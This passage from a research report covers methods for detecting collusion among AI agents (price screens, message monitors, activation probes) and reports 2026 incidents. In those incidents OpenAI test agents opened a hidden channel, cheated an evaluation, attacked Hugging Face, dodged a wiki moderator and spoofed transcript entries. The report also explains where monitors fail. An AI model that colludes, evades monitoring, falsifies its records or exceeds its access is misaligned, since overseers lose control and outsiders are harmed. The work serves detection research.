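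A monitor that has only prices could measure how strongly each agent's price follows its rival's. Fish and colleagues did this with a regression that predicted an agent's price from both agents' previous prices. When a rival had charged 1.00 more in the previous period, an agent charged about 0.10 more under the instruction that led to higher prices and 0.02 more under the other instruction. Costs were constant in these markets, so they could not have caused the pattern. In a real market, a rise in wholesale prices that reached one seller a day before the other would produce a similar pattern, so the monitor would have to include costs in the regression.

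An operator with access to the agents can do better by experimenting on copies of them:

1. Give each agent the cost and demand information without its rivals' prices. If the agents still choose the same price, the shared model probably explains the match.
2. Restart the copied market from a recorded point and cut one seller's price.
3. Compare the other sellers' prices with a second copy in which nobody made a cut. A temporary drop followed by a return to the old level would be evidence of punishment.
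4. Repeat the test many times, because language models give varying answers.

Fish and colleagues used a similar restart to find out why their agents kept prices high. They replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and its next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. So the prospect of retaliation influenced the agents' prices, though the effect of a single sentence was small.

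A positive result in step 3 would be much stronger evidence than a screen, but a negative result would not clear the sellers. Lee's Claude and Gemini agents usually ignored undercutting once prices had settled, so they would often pass this test while still charging far more than the competitive price.

### Collusion between traders

In financial markets, collusion can take the form of trading too little. A speculator who knows that a share is undervalued makes money by buying it, but the purchases push up the price and reveal the information. If several speculators know the same thing, competition leads each to buy before the others, even though they would earn more together if they all bought slowly. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found in simulations that AI speculators learned to trade slowly without agreement, communication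 or intent.

Goldstein (2026), in a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, describes two ways that trading algorithms can come to collude. When there is little random trading in the market, the algorithms can infer from a sudden price movement that one of them has traded too aggressively, and they punish that trader. When there is a lot of random trading, they can't tell, but an algorithm that suffers an unlucky loss with an aggressive strategy may abandon it too early and never learn that it was profitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". In both cases trading becomes harder and prices contain less information, but only the first involves punishment that a monitor could find.

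A second study by the same researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, examines agents that consider how today's trades will affect later prices. The model also includes trend-following investors, who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited funds. The agents buy aggressively together, the trend-followers push the price up further, and the agents then sell together before it falls. Goldstein dates the study to 2025, and Knowledge at Wharton publicized it in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

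A price-variance screen flags unusually stable prices, but this kind of coordination makes prices more volatile. A more suitable screen would use each account's trades to find groups that repeatedly build up the same position and then sell at the same time. Innocent traders can also do this if they react to the same news or follow the same automatic rule, as Kohli's simulated investors did when they all sold after a fall. However, innocent traders who sell into a crash usually lose money, while the planning agents profit over the whole cycle. A monitor should therefore also calculate each group's profit over that cycle.

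These results come from models and simulations. Goldstein notes that limited data make empirical analysis difficult, so nobody yet knows how common such trading is or how well a screen would detect it.

### Why a flag is not proof of an agreement

Competition law generally distinguishes collusion by agreement from parallel conduct, in which firms behave alike but each makes its own decision. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and charge the same price may not have agreed on anything. Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, so it would not cover the tacit collusion in their experiments. A screen can show that prices are hard to explain by competition, but not how they came about.

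Goldstein notes that investigators of human cartels look for communication or a shared intention, but both may be absent between AI agents. Fish and colleagues imagine merchants who have no wish to collude and give their agents ordinary instructions to make a profit. The agents might still raise prices together. The instructions would be poor evidence against the merchants, because small differences in harmless wording had large effects in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

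Profits don't show which agent raised prices either. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents set the highest opening prices and tended to keep prices up, but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced slightly below them. Penalizing the firm that raised prices would therefore mean penalizing a different firm from the one that gained most.

Firms may nevertheless be responsible for what their agents do. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, expect regulators to ask whether a company could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. They conclude that a company can't avoid liability just because an algorithm made the decision. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." These are the views of officials and lawyers, and they don't remove the need to prove an offence.

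A flag is a reason to collect other evidence. Idowu and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which continuous screening produces warnings and a strong enough pattern leads to a detailed audit. For agents, the audit could cover their instructions, any private data that competitors shared through a common supplier, and the agents' messages and internal computations. A marketplace has more freedom than a court because it can ban certain pricing or trading patterns and enforce the ban without proving an agreement.

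## How can collusion be detected from what agents write and compute?

When agents review code or divide up work, a monitor can look for collusion in their decisions, their messages or the computations inside the models, but not in prices.

Agents in these teams can collude without being told to. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two language-model agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A software bug limits how much the agents can send, so neither receives enough to check the other's work properly, but they sometimes accept it anyway. Rose and colleagues found that at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds (48%) across 48 runs. Another language model examined what the agents wrote about their verdicts and found collusive reasoning in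 only 2 of those 229 rounds.

These numbers may overstate collusion, because a round counts even if only one agent misbehaved. Rose and colleagues also don't know whether the agents acted deliberately or judged badly. Either way, the operator gets a review that approves unchecked work. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) cites a clearer case from September 2026, in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated to cheat on their evaluation using an exploit.

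### Measuring the loss to the group

An outcome audit ignores what agents say and compares the result with the best one available. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built such an audit for teams that are supposed to cooperate. Their agents allocate software tickets, schedule meetings or transfer hospital patients, and every combination of choices has a known reward. The audit uses two main measures:

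overall regret = best possible total reward − actual total reward

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected colluders

An agent's own regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Suppose agents A, B, C and D choose tickets, and A and B are suspected of colluding. The team could have earned 20 with the best allocation of tickets but earned 16, so overall regret is 4. A and B could not have gained by switching tickets. C could have earned 3 more and D 1 more, perhaps because A falsely told them that the better tickets were taken. The suspects' average regret is 0 and the others' is 2, so the coalition advantage, which is the difference between the two averages, is 2.

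Collusion that mainly redistributes rewards may not show up in overall regret. In the hospital tests, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to benefit themselves while leaving the total reward unchanged. When the coalition included the agent that controlled shared resources, overall regret stayed close to normal, but the coalition usually had an advantage. Coalitions without that agent often failed to achieve their goal, so an operator should watch the agents that control shared resources most closely.

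To test for unprompted collusion, the researchers gave two agents in each team a secret channel but ordinary cooperative instructions. They compared these teams with others that had only a public channel. In a prompted version, they also told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward. GPT-5.4 rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Change compared with a public channel only | Unprompted | Prompted |
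|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, and that unprompted collusion is mostly hidden from anyone reading the messages. The count of 11 out of 19 models is weak support for this because it includes any model whose advantage increased at all. If the channel had no effect and advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more models would still show an increase about a third of the time. For 15 or more models, the probability is about 1%. A private channel also lets two agents exchange more information, which could help them without any collusion, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy.

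The test gives more convincing evidence of how often agents' messages and actions differ. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then made ordinary choices, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in advantage and the change in rating was only −0.24 in the unprompted teams and −0.14 in the prompted ones. A monitor that read only messages would flag some agents that did no harm and miss others that benefited.

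Outcome audits, like the profit gain for prices, need a benchmark that real work seldom provides. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the result of normal operation as the benchmark instead of the true optimum. Their audit also assumes that the auditor knows which agents to suspect. Without that knowledge, the auditor would have to check all 45 pairs in a team of ten, and some of them will have an advantage by luck.

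### Reading the messages

A text monitor can be a classifier that counts words or a language model that reads the whole conversation. It works on any agent whose messages the operator can see, including agents that run on closed models.

In the preprint *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested both kinds on simulated committees of three to eight agents. The agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote for one of two options. The evidence supports one option, but the colluders have a private instruction to steer the committee toward the other, called the target, without being noticed. If there are several colluders, they also share a private channel that the monitor can't see. The main test contains 1,900 harmless discussions and 1,000 attempts at collusion, 41% of which succeeded.

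Two language models that judged the conversations after the vote reached an AUROC of 0.97 on successful attempts. But a rule that flagged every committee in which someone voted for the target reached 0.990. Votes for the target are part of the definition of success, so a monitor with access to them already has the answer. When the judges had to decide before the vote and failed attempts were included, their AUROC fell to 0.67. NARCBench, Rose and colleagues' benchmark, scores its main committee task after the vote, so its results have the same problem.

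At a 1% false-alarm rate, one judge caught 10% of collusion attempts before the vote and the other caught 25%. Two classifiers trained on the agents' messages caught 18% and 20%. One reason these rates are low is that in 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Most of those attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones.

Mohsin and Rahman also built a classifier whose input was the option each agent had supported in each round. It caught 5% of attempts. They treat this as an upper limit on how many attempts can be detected from the public record, but the text classifiers and the better judge caught several times as many. The limit therefore applies to monitors that use only this input, and the wording of the messages must contain further evidence.

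Some covert coordination leaves too little evidence in the text for any reader to detect it. NARCBench includes a card game designed to test this case. Claude Sonnet detected only 11 of the game's 20 collusive runs, even after the researchers showed it examples from the committee task.

### Reading the activations

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Researchers had already used probes to detect when a single model was lying, and Rose and colleagues extended the method to groups of models.

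In their main task, four agents sit on a committee and two of them have secret instructions to collude. There are 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, each run once with colluders and once without. The researchers build the probe as follows:

1. They record each agent's activations.
2. They rescale every number to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. They train a logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, on colluders and honest agents. It gives each activation a weight, and together the weights define a direction.
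4. They score a new agent by how far its activations lie along that direction.

The monitor must now turn its one score per agent into one decision about the group. Suppose the four scores are 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4. NARCBench compares five ways of combining them.

| Method | Calculation | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score | 2.1 |
| Deception Split | Average of the top two minus average of the bottom two | 1.9 − (−0.1) = 2.0 |
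| Asymmetry Probe | A second classifier combines the variance, range, split and average | Depends on its training |
| Sorted Concatenation | A second classifier reads all the agents' activations, joined in order of their scores | Needs the activations |
| Activation Alignment | Average similarity between the activations of every pair | Needs the activations |

Peak Suspicion suits a group in which one agent stands out, and Deception Split suits one in which two agents stand out from two others. If all four agents scored 2, Peak Suspicion would be 2 but Deception Split would be zero. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every number of colluders and every strength of signal, and in their experiments the best method varied with the model and the task. An operator therefore has to choose a method before knowing which one will work, and the best score in a published table overstates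 how well that choice is likely to perform.

Deception Split also assumes that there are two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman avoid this by trying every possible size:

group score = (average inside the group − average outside it) ÷ √(1/number inside + 1/number outside)

Averages over fewer agents vary more by chance, and the square root adjusts for this. In the example, the highest-scoring agent alone gives 1.39, the top two give 2.00 and the top three give 1.50. The monitor reports 2.00 as the group's risk and flags the top two as suspects. For any given size, the group with the highest score consists of the highest-scoring agents, so with eight agents the monitor needs seven calculations instead of one for each of 254 possible groups.

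Mohsin and Rahman's alternative rule compares each agent's score with the typical scores of honest agents and colluders, then adds up the evidence from all the agents that look more like colluders. This rule doesn't need a contrast between agents in the group, so it works better when nearly all of them collude. With the researchers' best probe, this rule and the one based on the highest single score detected 82% to 95% of attempts by coalitions of two to seven agents.

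A monitor can also combine evidence over time. Rose and colleagues describe a method that resembles betting, but leave testing it to later work. In each round, the monitor calculates a p-value, which is the chance that honest agents would produce a score at least as suspicious. A formula converts the p-value into a multiplier, which the monitor applies to a running total that starts at 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives a multiplier of 4.45, while 0.5 gives 0.64. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole run below 1%, the monitor raises the alarm only when the total reaches 100. Three rounds with p-values of 0.01 bring the total to 88, and a fourth triggers the alarm by raising it to about 390. The 1% limit depends on accurate p-values, which are hard to obtain if honest agents change how they work.

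Rose and colleagues tested the probes on four open-weight models. AUROC was 1.00 on committees from fields that were not in the probe's training data, and 0.99 to 1.00 with the best method on the card game. Results were weaker on six new kinds of task, such as code review and stock trading. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Mohsin and Rahman re-analysed the released data for these tasks and found that the best method for each model caught 17% to 23%. They note that the data contain at most 36 harmless runs, so a false-alarm rate of 1% in practice means no false alarms. Thirty-six runs are too few to predict how many false alarms a busy network would produce.

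### Finding pairs without labelled examples

A probe needs examples of collusion to learn from, and operators have none for tactics that nobody has anticipated. Molinari and Bettineschi developed J-PACT (Jacobian Pair Contrast), a method that needs no such examples. It looks for ideas that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group.

The method relies on the Jacobian lens, a tool by Gurnee and colleagues that translates activations into words that the model is inclined to say, even if it never says them. The "J-space" in the paper's title is the part of the activations that the lens can describe with a small number of such words. J-PACT works as follows:

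1. The lens gives each agent a short list of words with weights, and J-PACT divides each weight by the agent's total.
2. For each word, it multiplies two agents' shares and takes the square root. This measures how strongly the pair shares the word.
3. It subtracts the average sharing between either member of the pair and the agents outside it. A negative result counts as zero.
4. It averages the results over layers of the model, rounds of conversation and the words that stood out for the pair.
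5. The highest-scoring pair gives the score for the whole group.

Suppose "mislead" has a share of 4% in agent A, 9% in B and 1% in each of C and D. A and B share the word with a strength of √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06. The strength is 0.02 between A and either C or D, and 0.03 between B and either C or D, which averages 0.025. The contrast for A and B is 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.035. A word like "budget" that has a share of 5% in all four agents has a contrast of zero, because the whole committee is discussing it.

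Molinari and Bettineschi compared J-PACT with the NARCBench probes on four open-weight models. They averaged the probes' results over all five ways of combining scores, so a probe can do better than these figures.

| Task | Average AUROC, NARCBench probes | Average AUROC, J-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Committees | 0.993 | 0.921 |
| Card game | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Six new kinds of task | 0.729 | 0.519 |

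J-PACT does well for a method without labelled examples. On the committees, its AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round of observation to 0.92 after three. On the new tasks, it was close to guessing. The agents there have different roles, so two honest agents may share words because their work is similar, and J-PACT observed each agent only once. It also can't compare agents that run on different models, because their activations don't have a common meaning.

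With four agents, J-PACT can't distinguish the colluding pair from the remaining pair, because it subtracts the same outside connections from both. When it flagged a committee, its top pair was one of these two pairs in 99% of cases, so an operator would have to inspect both.

### Does a probe detect the decision or the instruction?

In the tests of the NARCBench probes, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do.

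Mohsin and Rahman added refusers to separate the decision to collude from the secret instruction and the invitation to talk privately that colluders receive. Refusers receive both, plus a note stating that they have decided not to take part, and then decline in the private channel. A monitor that detects the decision to collude should not flag them.

The published NARCBench method failed this test even after retraining on the new committees. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was 0.46, which is no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents with a private channel and an honest reason to coordinate, compared with 19% of agents with no special instruction.

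The obvious fix is to include refusers and honest coordinators among the harmless training examples. The resulting probe caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the refusers' instructions contain an extra sentence about refusing, so the probe could succeed by detecting that sentence. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages, had the model reprocess the same public messages, and applied the probe to the new activations, AUROC fell to 0.61.

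A weakness of this removal test is that it gives the probe input unlike its training data. The drop was also smaller elsewhere, to 0.75 on a code-review task and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models. But two other results support the same conclusion. The probe flagged 59% of committees in which the colluders never acted on their instruction, and when it ran during the discussion, it usually flagged the committee in the same round that the instruction arrived.

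Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision to take part by giving agents the instruction and telling them that taking part was optional. Some agents joined and others refused. A probe trained on these two groups can't succeed by recognising the instruction, because both groups received it. The table compares this probe's AUROC with those of the earlier probes.

| Agents compared | Published method | Probe retrained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
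|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose to refuse | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into them and honestly trained agents | – | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The third row shows that activations contain information about the decision, but the probe trained on free choices still isn't a good monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first version caught 19% of attempts. Adding more kinds of harmless agents to the training data raised this to 45%, but that version was exploratory, so the figure may be optimistic. Adding more examples of agents that chose to join didn't help. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement of any kind.

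For the last row, the researchers trained agents on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed from the training text. A control group was trained on honest coordinators' replies. No agent was instructed to collude, but the first group voted for the target in 96% of cases, while the control group never did. The retrained probe ranked these agents almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, so it must respond to more than the words of an instruction. Its AUROC was 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public.

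A probe can rank runs well and still be unusable as an alarm. At the threshold set on the earlier committees, the retrained probe flagged every run with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained agents and 28% of runs with the unmodified model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. This experiment covered ten scenarios, and the authors accept that the probes may have detected a trace of the colluders' writing style instead of a goal.

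When Mohsin and Rahman moved the retrained probe between committees and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% to 4%. Recall fell from 87% to 71% when they told agents about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss, but an operator would first have to notice that the scores had shifted.

A probe that mostly detects instructions is still useful when the operator doesn't know every instruction an agent has received, for example because an attacker has hijacked the agent or hidden an instruction in a document it processed. The probe also detects instructions in unfamiliar wording. It caught 86% of attempts, while a word-counting classifier applied directly to the instructions and private messages caught 49%. An alarm means only that the agent may have received a harmful instruction, so the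 operator still has to check whether the agent acted on it.

All these probes need the model's activations, which customers of closed models can't access. If a group's agents run on models from several providers, each provider could score the agents running on its models, but someone would have to collect the scores and put them on a common scale. The experiments don't test this arrangement.

### Does J-PACT face the same objection?

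J-PACT could flag two agents for receiving a secret instruction, whether or not they obeyed it. It looks for words that two agents share with no other agent, and an instruction given only to those two would supply such words. This could happen even though J-PACT, unlike a probe, isn't trained on labelled colluders and so can't learn to recognise their instructions. Molinari and Bettineschi tested it only on NARCBench, where the colluders had such an instruction and the agents in the control runs did not.

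Before the agents began to reply, the lens showed words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the activations of 86% of colluders, compared with 33% of the same agents when they had honest instructions. An agent that intends to mislead would probably produce this result, but so might one that has just read an instruction to mislead. The clearest difference was in words of remorse, such as "apologize" and "regret", which appeared in 51 of 100 colluders and 3 of the honestly instructed agents. A model might also begin a refusal with such words.

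There is some evidence that the lens picks up more than the instruction. When the researchers changed two of the concepts in one agent's activations in the card game, the agent understood its partner's covert message differently. Changing random concepts had no such effect. The lens therefore reads information that the agent uses, but this doesn't show that J-PACT's score would be low for a pair of agents that refused to collude.

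The objection probably applies, and agents that coordinate honestly may be even harder to tell apart from colluders than agents that refuse to collude, because two agents privately assigned to check the evidence would share a topic that the others lack. J-PACT's poor results on tasks with different roles also suggest this. Testing J-PACT with Mohsin and Rahman's controls, pairs that refuse and pairs that coordinate honestly, would settle the question. Until then, its AUROC of 0.92 shows that it can find two agents that share a secret, which may or may not be collusion.

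### Detecting collusion that nobody requested

None of the probes was trained on agents that began to collude without being instructed to. Rose and colleagues applied theirs, without retraining, to the agents that approved each other's unchecked work. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods were between 0.49 and 0.51. The direction learned from instructed colluders may be what fails to transfer, since the two better methods use full activations and the others use only the probes' scores.

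Mohsin and Rahman's own probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on conversations that Shi and colleagues had released. A simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89, because the agents colluded openly. Rose and colleagues found collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 rounds, but they used different transcripts and looked only at what agents wrote about their verdicts. Whether uninstructed collusion is visible in text may depend on the model and the situation, so an operator shouldn't drop the text monitor because a probe did better on instructed colluders.

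An outcome test may be the most reliable test for agents that review each other. The operator can send them work with known faults and count how often they approve it. This would expose worthless reviews whether the agents were colluding or careless.

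## What did the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026 show about detection?

Researchers have tested most of the detectors described so far on simulated markets or on their own small teams of agents. In 2026, thousands of agents coordinated without being told to in two incidents outside such experiments. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing found an unintended way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked another company. Between May and early July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a public German wiki to share answers to timed research questions. The researchers who found the wiki activity regard the two groups as distinct.

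### The July message board

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can break into software through one specified weakness. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. For many of them, OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents noticed traces of others in a shared service for installing software and began leaving messages there.

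The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

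The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained them. One agent organised much of the search for a way around the check they expected. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results might help the rest. An audit that looks for agents gaining at the expense of others would probably have cleared these volunteers.

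### How long it took to notice

OpenAI traces the board to a training run on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. According to its technical report of August 2026, the company noticed signs of trouble four times.

| Date | Days since the first note | What drew attention | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 14 | A team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission | The agents kept using the board |
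| 27 June | 46 | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the board but let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | 54 | The installation service had failed under heavy agent traffic | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the service |
| 19 July | 68 | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face a day later |

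Detection worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the alert to agents using the board to move through the network. But OpenAI seems to have had no prescribed response to contact between supposedly isolated agents. The responders' findings also did not reach the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. In its public account, OpenAI acknowledges that these leaders did not know of the board or understand what the contact between agents meant.

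Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were running a new board on the rebuilt service. They ran their first command on a Hugging Face server 72 hours after the new board's first message. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, when it found that they had held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

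OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in that reasoning. However, the company made the estimate after studying the incident and gives no false-alarm rate.

### The public wiki

Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues at the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported the wiki case on 4 September. DSEWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Agents then posted about 18,000 messages there in six weeks under 3,700 names they chose themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

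Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a volunteer moderator noticed the spam nine days later, on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. By 19 June, the agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". According to eChai's notes on the report, for five days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, but his account does not show what the company had noticed by then.

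The German wiki's moderator had seen pages that did not belong on his site and removed them, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August. The researchers found the activity almost three months after he did, and no alert had led them to it. After the Hugging Face attack, they asked a language model what kinds of website agents might be able to write on, and searched for those. Willison quotes Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the report came out, but the quoted passage doesn't explain how.

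The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong but indirect. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and about 98.5% of their nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, as do many other companies. The investigators worked from the wiki's records, which don't include the agents' private reasoning, and they are unsure whether the agents were in training or under evaluation. The number of names isn't a reliable count of agents.

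The published scale is a minimum. Five days after the report, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described similar activity on other websites. A day later, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites.

### Which indicators should have reacted?

The indicators in this table were chosen with hindsight, and choosing them is easy once the outcome is known. Each date is the earliest on which that indicator could in principle have shown a signal.

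| Indicator | Earliest date | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write files to a service meant for installing software | 20 April | Ordinary installations also leave entries there |
| One agent reads what another wrote | 13 May | Many agents used one shared login, so the records may not have separated them |
| Edits to the wiki exceed their usual number | 24 May | The wiki belonged to someone else |
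| Agents on separate tasks visit the same obscure website | 24 May | Agents with similar questions may need the same source |
| Agents reach parts of the internet that should be closed to them | 26 May | Some training runs had permission to go online |

The most useful of these is a link between agents that should have had none, because the normal number of such links is zero. Most measures of concentration or correlation need a baseline, but here a single link would have been a breach. The interaction graph of the 1,200 agents on the July board should have had no links among its 719,400 possible pairs. A few hours after the first message, it would have connected more than 50 agents.

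To map the links between agents correctly, a monitor would still have had to record which agent wrote each entry and which agents read it. If it had linked any two agents that used the installation service, it would have linked nearly all of them.

A threshold of zero would also have flagged harmless behaviour. OpenAI found that agents often wrote the first notes as memory or to test a system, and that other agents that found the notes inferred they were not alone. For a monitor looking only for collusion, an alarm about such a note would be a false positive, but it would still be worth acting on because the channel began with these notes.

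Impossible tasks could have served as a leading indicator. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the longer they reasoned. An operator could remove tasks that no model solves, or monitor agents more closely while they work on them. But the operator can't tell an impossible task from a hard one until enough attempts have failed.

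Even a small sample of the service's contents might have raised suspicion in July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the non-message entries in the part that held the main board were related to cheating on security tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use.

OpenAI couldn't have counted the wiki's edits without watching the site. But Willison infers that the agents' web traffic passed through a server that OpenAI controlled. If so, OpenAI could have seen from the server's records that agents with separate tasks kept returning to a site that almost nobody else used.

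Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report how often these indicators would trigger during harmless runs. A rule that catches both incidents might still raise too many alarms to investigate.

### False entries in the transcripts

The July agents also falsified some of the records that a monitor would use. A transcript contains an agent's reasoning, the commands it gives to its tools and the results. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%), Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that an agent appeared to run one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

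All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials of the technique. But their classifier missed some, including falsification by the agent that founded the main board, so the true share is probably higher. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was always to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

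OpenAI's report is more reassuring, stating that no attempt the company observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues, who did not see that report before publication, state that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received. OpenAI should clarify whether they do.

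These entries were false when they were written, so a hash chain would not have exposed them, but comparing them with a second record, such as the log of the service that received the command, might have. Wijk and colleagues made a similar comparison to check whether their data were complete, searching the transcripts for the actions that had written 100 random messages from the board. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that because of gaps in the transcripts they could see only a little over 90%. A monitor could run the same comparison continuously and raise an alarm whenever an action appears in only one of the two records.

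The second record must also be kept where the agents can't access it. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that ran the installation service, and OpenAI didn't copy the board's contents until 20 July. The investigators think agents are unlikely to have changed the messages, but can't rule it out. If the service had sent each entry to a separate system as it arrived, the investigators would have less doubt.

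The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the dates covered and could redact non-public information, and the investigators spent only six days on its premises. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators noticed no lies from the reviewing agents but aren't confident that they would have caught any. A company that monitors a model with copies of the same model would have the same problem.

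### A test that could give only one answer

The wiki data are public, so others can test whether a statistical monitor would have found the coordination. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed 14,591 revisions, each a saved change to a page. The basic test works as follows:

1. List every pair of revisions to the same page within a set time, such as 24 hours.
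2. Count the pairs in which two different agents made the revisions.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among the revisions at random and count again. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Compare the real count with the shuffled ones. If it is higher than almost all of them, different agents edited the same pages close together more often than chance would explain.

In Murtuza's first version, the program removed all pairs made by a single agent before the test began. The test therefore found that different agents had made all 2,286,667 remaining pairs, with a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like overwhelming evidence of coordination. This mistake is easy to make when the same list is also used to draw a graph of links between agents.

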